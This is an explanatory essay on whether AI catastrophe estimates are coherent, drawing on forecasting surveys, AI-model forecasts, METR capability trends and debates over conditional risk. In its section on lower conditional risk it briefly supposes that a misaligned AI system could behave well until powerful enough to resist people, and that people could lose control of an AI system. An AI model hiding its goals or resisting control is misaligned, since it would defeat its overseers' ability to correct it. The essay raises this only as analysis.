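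Question format affects the coherence of estimates as well as their accuracy. Someone who put the overall risk at one in 15 million and then the risk under rapid progress at 5% would be implying a probability of about 0.0001% for rapid progress. They might not believe that, and the number could just reflect the change of format. A fair test needs to ask the overall and conditional questions in the same format, and that format should make small answers easy to give, because the risk if progress is slow may be far below 1%.

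Some estimates of exactly 1% may just mean "very unlikely". A person who thinks in whole percentages can't go lower without saying zero. If their actual view is closer to one in a thousand, calculating a conditional risk from the 1% will overstate how dangerous they think fast progress would be. The maximum would be 0.2% instead of 2% if they gave fast progress a 50% chance. Experienced forecasters are less likely to round up this way, and the medians of 0.08% and 0.0001% in these surveys show that many were willing to use very small numbers.

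Of 163 tournament forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, seven were exactly 0%, and six of those came from superforecasters. Some may have been rounding down. Taken literally, a forecast of zero is a much stronger claim than a forecast of one in a billion, because it requires the risk to be zero in every scenario that could happen, however fast AI develops and however badly people manage it.

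The other 156 forecasts ranged from about one in 100 billion to about 92%. Their median was almost exactly 1%, which falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% because it includes everyone. Their geometric mean, an average that gives more influence to very small numbers, was about 0.4%. A single zero would have made the geometric mean zero, so using it means leaving zeros out or replacing them. The median barely changes either way, which is a good reason to use it for such forecasts despite its other faults.

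A median can also hide a wide range of answers. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but their individual answers in the first stage of the tournament ranged from zero to 21.9%.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now produce such estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects new forecasts from leading models every week. Each model searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. *AIRO* launched in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figures are the medians of the models' answers.

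| Event and date | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates are higher than the experts' in every row. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts is 6%, so the middle two must average 6%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the four models therefore gave at least 4.5%, and only Opus 5's estimate was close to 1%.

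This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because companies train their models on much of the same text, and models that search the web may find the same sources, including the experts' published forecasts. The models also had three more months of news than the panel did.

AIRO includes its own test of how risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimated the risk again, assuming a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under that assumption. That would raise the overall estimate from 0.47% to about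 0.67%.

An increase of that size is easy to reconcile with the overall estimate. The 75th percentile is the middle of the upper half of outcomes, so we can use it as a rough stand-in for that half. The risk in either half can be at most twice the overall risk, and 1.42 times is well below that limit. If the upper half carries 1.42 times the overall risk, the lower half must carry about 0.58 times, or 0.27% by 2030. A much higher estimate for slower progress would be inconsistent with the other two estimates.

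The LEAP experts' median catastrophe estimate, assuming rapid progress by 2030, is 3.3 times their overall median. That scenario is a much larger change than a somewhat higher benchmark score in six months. The higher score is a far weaker sign of danger, and many models that reached it would still fall well short of the rapid scenario.

AI models that are good at ordinary forecasts may not be good at conditional ones. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. But Alexander wrote in November 2026 that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts he spoke to thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person.

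Part of the difficulty is that the real world happens only once, so nobody can see what would have happened under a different condition. The institute is therefore also testing models on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, replay it many times and compare the results with the models' predictions.

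## What happens when the conditional risk is itself uncertain

Suppose a forecaster has listened to both sides and thinks that the people who worry most about fast AI progress are probably wrong. "Probably" leaves some chance that they are right, and the conditional risk has to include it. Let q be the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, that the pessimistic account of the fast world is correct. Let H be the risk of catastrophe in the fast world if that account is correct, and L the risk if it isn't. Then

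r = q × H + (1 − q) × L

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the conditional risk is 0.5% (L) and a 10% chance (q) that it is 30% (H). The forecaster's overall conditional risk is then 3.45%, nearly seven times L.

To find the most generous limit on q, assume that there is no risk from any other source, so that L and the residual risk are both zero. The overall estimate p is then w × q × H, and q can be at most p / (w × H). For an overall estimate of 1%, these are the highest possible values of q:

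| Weight on the fast world | H = 10% | H = 20% | H = 30% | H = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 6.7% | 4% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

A forecaster who gives the fast world even odds and accepts 30% for H must be at least 93% sure that the pessimists are wrong. If the forecaster gives the fast world 80%, the requirement rises to almost 96%. Any risk from other sources lowers the maximum probability the forecaster can give to the pessimists being right. At even odds, that maximum drops from 6.7% to 3.4% if L and the residual risk are both 0.5%.

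A forecaster can easily miss this when giving a best guess of r. They may estimate the danger of the fast world using only the account they believe, which puts it at 0.5%, well below the 2% that an overall estimate of 1% allows at even odds. The same forecaster might give the pessimists a one in five chance of being right, which sounds like firm disagreement. But a fifth of the pessimists' 30% is 6%, and even odds on the fast world then make the overall estimate about 3%.

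The final medians from the 2023 debate were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried experts. Someone who thinks one of these figures is right, and whose own estimate is 1%, can assign only a 4.4% probability to the worried experts' figure.

### The chance that an argument for safety is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the general argument about physics experiments. Some people feared that particle colliders, such as the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had published arguments that the risk was negligible. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

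P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, ¬A means it is flawed, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

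One such mistake occurred in the safety case for an earlier American collider, which relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had never destroyed the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that people would see the same evidence even in a universe where such disasters were common, because only survivors can observe anything. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to lawsuits over such experiments. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody has made an error is far larger than that.

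An estimate of 1% is much less sensitive to small doubts. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw could raise it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the flaw made catastrophe certain. Ord and colleagues say their correction matters mainly for very low estimates. It still matters for AI because arguments about how people would control advanced AI are much less secure than arguments in physics. A 10% chance that such an argument fails does not seem excessive, and if H is 30%, it could add about three percentage points to the conditional risk.

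However, a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the case for safety fails, and a one in three chance that the pessimists are right if it does. Then q is 6.7%, which is just within the limit at even odds. Setting q to 20% would triple the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the pessimists are right.

Several independent arguments can also justify a low q. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider included an argument that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and further arguments in case that was wrong. If two independent arguments for the safety of AI each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 6.25%. But if both depend on AI not getting far ahead of its human opponents, and there is a 15% chance that it will, the chance that both fail is at least 15%.

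### How much credence the pessimists deserve

The pessimists may be overstating H. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster is safer reporting the high end of their range.

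If H is 10% instead of 30%, q can be as high as 20% at even odds. But a less extreme account is also easier to believe, so a forecaster who lowers H may have to raise q. The 1% estimate limits only the product of H and q, which can't be more than 2% at even odds.

H also differs from the risk that pessimists report, because their figure already includes their own doubts. The worried group in the 2023 debate put the conditional risk at about 23%. If its members were only half convinced by the pessimistic account, and saw no risk otherwise, their H would be about 46%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, and that figure should already allow for the chance that the optimists are right. So 10% is not an especially pessimistic value for H.

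One can also argue that the pessimists deserve very little credence, no matter how many experts agree with them. A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 debate, wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter thought that an argument of this kind is almost certainly not an exception if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter also suspected the worried side of more bias, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

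This is a good reason to set q below 50%, but it less clearly justifies 4%. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the worried group. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people on each side take cues from one another, the number who hold a view is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

There is no agreed rule for how far to defer to people one disagrees with. The blog post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* works through 11 claims about AI and arrives at a 42.22% risk of doom. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The post gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight, which makes the average 17.42%, and acknowledges that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The average would fall to 1% only if the superforecasters had 99.7% of the weight.

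The post also mentions averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 5% with the same weights. This may be sensible for combining forecasts from two people who each know something the other doesn't. But if q is the probability that one account is true and the other false, the rule of total probability requires the ordinary average.

### Whether this could inflate any fear

Someone could invent a disaster, claim that it is certain if their theory is right, and ask for just a little credence in the theory. Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this worry in which dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Nobody can rule this out, but there is no plausible way for it to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. Before we give credence to a pessimistic account of AI, it should therefore explain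 how fast progress would lead to catastrophe and why slower progress would be less likely to.

A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify almost any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This doesn't fully settle the worry, because sceptics dispute those probabilities. Still, a forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance that the pessimists are right isn't relying on a one in a billion chance.

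Averaging over both accounts also lowers high estimates. If a sceptic at 0.12% and a worried expert at 20% each gave the other's view a 50% chance of being right, both would move by about ten points, to roughly 10%. Ord and colleagues likewise say that allowing for error raises an estimate only because it was very low to begin with.

### The typical world and the average

Uncertainty about the inputs might instead seem to favour the optimists. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argues this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won a third prize in a contest for work that could change Open Philanthropy's views on AI, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

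Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Bates then picked one answer to each question at random, usually from different people, and multiplied the six together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times, and about half of the results were below 3%. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

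A single low answer makes the result low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and an answer of 100% to the last question leaves that result unchanged.

Most results can be low without the mean being low, though. If a chain has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible risks are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are 9% or less, and the geometric mean is 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%. Ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying the two average probabilities, 50% and 50%, also gives 25%. So the uncertainty makes the typical risk lower than the mean, but it does not change the mean.

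The overall estimate p is an ordinary mean of the four possible risks. Someone who doesn't know which is real should count all of them, including the 81%, and put the chance of catastrophe at 25%.

The mean of Bates's simulation is about 9.6%. It can't be 1.6%, because about 5% of the results were 50% or higher, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points. The 18.7% figure is higher because Bates averaged the survey answers as odds, which gives more influence to answers close to 100%. Multiplying the ordinary averages for the six steps gives about 9.7%, almost the same as the simulation's mean.

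Mixing different people's answers also hides any tendency for the same person to be pessimistic about every step. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the products averaged about 17%.

The simulation supports Bates's claim that we more likely than not live in a world with less than a 3% risk, as far as one trusts the survey. That claim is about the typical world. Bates also claims that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk. If their estimates are meant as overall probabilities, this second claim is about the mean and doesn't follow from the first. For someone who thinks AGI is 50% likely and sees no other risk, a conditional risk of 1.6% gives an overall risk of 0.8%, but a conditional risk of 9.6% gives 4.8%.

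The spread of results still matters for deciding what to do. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, which doesn't depend on the 1.6%. As the essay acknowledges, anyone who learned that the risk was not low would have to raise their estimate a lot. In the two-step example, ruling out the three lower risks would raise it from 25% to 81%.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

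Every number in these calculations is a guess, and q may be the hardest to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk estimates normally rest on past cases or a dependable theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has anything comparable for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters should allow for errors in their own models, but point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

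No realistic track record could show whether a forecaster who says 1% should have said one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

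Even an accurate estimate of AI risk may not be very useful, because people might still not know what to prepare for. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Its planners hadn't thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of money or life, because we can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

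*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people who manage risks usually have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to support them. This is a good reason not to wait for precise probabilities, but it doesn't make a precise-looking 1% any more reliable.

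Ranges are a better way to show how little we know. Suppose a forecaster puts the weight on the fast world between 20% and 50%, the conditional risk between 1% and 10%, and the residual risk between 0.1% and 1%. The lowest and highest overall estimates are

20% × 1% + 80% × 0.1% = 0.28%

50% × 10% + 50% × 1% = 5.5%

People can disagree widely about the pessimists and still accept the range for the conditional risk. If H is 30% and L is zero, any value of q from 3.3% to 33% gives a conditional risk within that range.

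An overall estimate of 1% is near the bottom of what these ranges allow. Even with the lowest weight and the lowest residual risk, it requires a conditional risk of at most 4.6%. So a forecaster who accepts the ranges and still estimates 1% has to rule out more than half of the range for the conditional risk.

The middle of each range gives an overall estimate of about 2.3%. Changing one input at a time shows which uncertainty matters most:

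| Input that changes | Overall estimate at its low end | Overall estimate at its high end |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 20% to 50% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Conditional risk, 1% to 10% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Residual risk, 0.1% to 1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The conditional risk matters most here, and it is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

Ranges don't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the ends of the ranges are guesses too. They accept forecasts of AI risk as research and as something that may help private decision-makers, and object only to their use in public policy. Governments owe people an explanation when they impose burdens on them, for example by restricting the release of open AI models. A government that cites 1%, or a range of 0.28% to 5.5%, would still need to explain why it thinks a particular danger is real and a particular rule would reduce it.

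The objection doesn't affect the coherence test, since guesses can still contradict each other. The unreliability of the numbers doesn't favour low estimates either. If nobody has good evidence about how dangerous the fast world would be, it is hard to see how anyone could be 93% sure that the pessimists are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they wouldn't put any number on the pessimists' chances, but someone who takes that position can't use a 1% estimate as reassurance either.

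## How the estimate must move as evidence about speed arrives

Someone who becomes more confident that AI progress will be fast must also raise their overall estimate of catastrophe, unless they change their mind about how dangerous the fast or the benign world is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% in the fast world and 1% in the benign world. If the forecaster gives the fast world a 25% probability, the overall estimate is 2%. Raising that probability to 60% brings the estimate to 3.4%, and raising it to 90% brings the estimate to 4.6%.

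A forecaster who moves the weight on the fast world from 25% to 60% and still says 2% must have changed another number. Lowering the residual risk isn't enough, because with a conditional risk of 5%, the fast world alone now contributes three percentage points. If the residual risk stays at 1%, the conditional risk has to fall to about 2.7%. The forecaster may have a good reason to think the fast world is only about half as dangerous as it seemed, but should be able to explain it.

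Evidence about speed could also raise the estimated risk in the fast world, for example by showing that people will have less time to fix problems. If the probability of the fast world rises to 60% and the risk in that world rises from 5% to 6%, the overall estimate doubles to 4%.

### Today's estimate is an average of later ones

A forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after new evidence arrives, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who estimates 1% now but expects to estimate 3% on average next year already has reason to say 3%.

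Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 25% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 4% if progress is fast and zero otherwise, which makes 1% overall. If they will later find out whether progress is fast, their estimate has a 25% chance of rising to 4% and a 75% chance of falling to zero, so the average is still 1%. A later rise to 4% would not be a sign of a mistake, but they should be able to say today that it has a 25% chance of happening.

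The same rule limits how likely a large increase can be. Let c be the chance that someone now at 1% will ever reach 10%. If they reach it, their estimate is then 10%, and if they never do, it can't be lower than zero. So c × 10% can't be more than 1%, which means c is at most 10%. In general, the chance of an estimate ever growing by a factor of x is at most 1/x, so someone at 1% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%.

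The rule allows people to predict which way their estimate will probably move. Here are the doubter, the truster and the forecaster in between, who all start at 1% with a residual risk of 0.5%:

| Forecaster | Chance of learning that progress is fast | Estimate if it is | Estimate if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| In between | 25% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Truster | 80% | 1.125% | 0.5% |

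The truster should expect to become slightly more worried, and the doubter less worried, with a small chance of a big shock.

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) illustrates this with a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will probably become very capable but will probably be safe can expect to get more worried before they get less worried. But a passenger who jumps to 50% when no sign appears is being inconsistent, because they already expected to see no sign.

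### Why people react late

Many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4. That makes sense for those who hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but Carlsmith reacted the same way even though he had expected such progress. His explanation is that people can believe something in the abstract without it feeling real. Young men going to war may know that some of their friends will die and still be shocked when it happens.

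In 2023, when GPT-6 was a distant prospect, he imagined someone who gave it an 80% chance of being "scary smart". This person might put the risk of doom at 20% if GPT-6 was scary smart and 10% if it wasn't, which makes 18% overall. But if they would raise the 20% to 50% on meeting such a system, and they trust that later judgement, their overall estimate should already be 42%.

Carlsmith thinks his own 5% estimate from 2021 went wrong in this way. It implied a risk of about 8% if powerful AI systems arrived, but he realised he would be more frightened than that if he faced machines that could outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled the estimate. By the averaging rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a large increase was less likely than not. He says new evidence might have justified the change, or his first number might have been wrong.

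Fear felt up close can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash because they know they will feel doomed on the plane. Carlsmith says that whether to trust such fear is a judgement call, and he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. A forecaster at 1% could reply that they expect advanced AI to frighten them and the fear to be mistaken. That position is coherent as long as they are prepared to discount the fear when it comes.

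Waiting for respectable evidence doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose someone says they will keep their estimate below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for AI risk. If they think there is a 10% chance of that, and publication would raise their estimate to 1%, then this possibility alone contributes 0.1% to their current estimate.

People's estimates also rise and fall with their mood. A commenter on the essay calculated that someone should put the chance of their estimate swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times at less than 0.5%. Repeated swings between 1% and 10% are even harder to justify, because a single rise from 1% to 10% should have at most a 10% chance.

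But some probability estimates don't come from careful calculation. Carlsmith imagines someone forced to state the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰, without having received any powerful evidence about potatoes. If an old estimate was careless, it is better to correct it than to stay close to it for consistency.

### Evidence that AI is moving faster than forecasters expected

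AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Experts in the 2022 tournament had considered this nearly four times as likely as superforecasters had. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the speed of AI progress should now give a 79% probability to the experts being right. If the experts' view implies a weight of 30% on the fast world and the superforecasters' implies 10%, that person's weight on the fast world rises from 20% to about 26%. With a conditional risk of 5% and no residual risk, the overall estimate rises from 1% to 1.3%.

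The experts had also given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the actual results on three other AI tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Their probabilities were between two and three and a half times as high. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but this would greatly overstate the evidence, because the same improvements in language models could explain all four.

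Superforecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecast was even higher.

Newer forecasts of AI progress have also turned out too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, LEAP's median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

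Another measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on METR's original chart the time horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher concluded after only a month that their forecasts of AI's software skills were much too low.

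METR also calculates a stricter time horizon that requires success 80% of the time. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the longest such horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The speed of the trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two. What each doubling means is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

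### Reasons to raise the weight less

Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI is weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The way developers train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. As Newsroom America notes, developers have more trouble using it when success is hard to define exactly or results take a long time to become clear. Deciding which research question to pursue next is one example. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore carry over only partly to AI research.

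*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the fast world requires AI to match the best humans at most tasks, these gaps are a good reason to raise the weight on it less steeply than the software trend alone might suggest, but a weaker reason to leave the weight unchanged, because models are also improving at messy work.

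### The forecasters who changed their minds most

The largest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

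Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

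A result that was so unlikely under a model can justify a large change in the weight someone gives to fast progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The new forecasts also rely heavily on METR's study, so someone who has already raised their weight in response to the study shouldn't raise it by the same amount again because the forecasters raised theirs.

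The group had also moved its forecasts in the other direction before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts for automated coding more than a year earlier because progress had beaten their expectations.

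Even a reader who mostly rejects the new forecasts has to adjust their estimate somewhat. Suppose someone puts a 20% chance on the fast world by 2030, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in that world and none otherwise, for a total of 1%. They now think there is a 20% chance that the new forecasts are right. If they would raise their chance of the fast world to 80% in that case and leave it at 20% otherwise, their overall chance of the fast world becomes 32%, and their estimate of catastrophe rises to 1.6%.

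Faster AI research may also affect the conditional risk. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck. People have more time to react if fast progress levels off than if it keeps accelerating, so a forecaster might raise the weight a lot and the conditional risk only a little.

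### Whether risk estimates have followed

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. On the 2026 panel, the figure was 0.88%, about a fifth higher. That seems like a small increase after four years in which AI progress repeatedly exceeded superforecasters' expectations.

If the superforecasters doubled their weight on fast progress and saw almost no risk without it, they must have cut their estimate of the risk given fast progress by about 40%. But if they put the risk at 2.08% with fast progress and 0.58% without it, raising the weight from 10% to 20% would take the total from 0.73% to exactly 0.88%. Fast progress would then be less than four times as dangerous as slower progress, close to the fivefold difference that LEAP's experts see for 2050. So the small rise could be coherent, but only for people who think a large share of the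 danger would exist without fast progress.

The experts' median for 2050 fell from 5% in 2022 to 2% in 2026, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two studies differ in whom they asked and how. The tournament's figure came from about 30 AI experts, while LEAP's much larger panel also includes economists and policy experts. The tournament's participants debated for months, whereas Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The superforecasters in the two studies may also differ, so the rise in their estimate from 0.73% to 0.88% doesn't show how any one person's view changed.

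A fairer comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the same 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters to predict AI's impact by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

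Individual changes were more mixed, with about 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one. The averaging rule allows a rise across the whole group, because everyone had seen the same nine months of news, which could have been surprising.

The superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than the experts did, as we would expect if they had previously underestimated AI progress more. But greater impact need not mean greater danger. Electricity changed the world without killing a tenth of humanity, and some panellists may have raised their forecasts because they expect more benefits. Asking the same people twice about catastrophe would better test whether their risk estimates have kept up.

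### What could justify a lower conditional risk

A forecaster can raise the weight and keep an overall estimate of 1% if they have a good enough reason to lower the conditional risk. One reason might be that AI has become much more capable and nothing terrible has happened. How reassuring this is depends on what the pessimists predicted.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers the fear that sending new weapons to Ukraine would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. It compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2% risk with a theory that there is no risk. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without an attack should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, if the pessimistic theory of AI is that each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten safe generations should lower that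 theory's probability only from 50% to 45%.

Smaller failures can be more informative. Suppose the pessimistic account implies a 50% chance that people will seriously lose control of an AI system during the next generation, and the optimistic account implies 10%. If the two accounts start out equally likely, a generation without such an incident lowers the probability of the pessimistic account to 36%, and an incident raises it to 83%. An incident should therefore alarm anyone who would have been reassured by its absence.

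Calm years are much less reassuring if both accounts predict them. A misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist people, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence that it was aligned. In Carlsmith's river example, the passenger may not be able to hear whether the waterfall is big or small until the boat is very close.

Companies and governments could also reduce the danger by slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As an experiment, the company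 will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

The delay postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median effect at two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

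Two or three days can hardly change the probability assigned to fast progress by 2030. The case for a lower conditional risk depends on what Anthropic does with the time and whether other companies follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public pretence.

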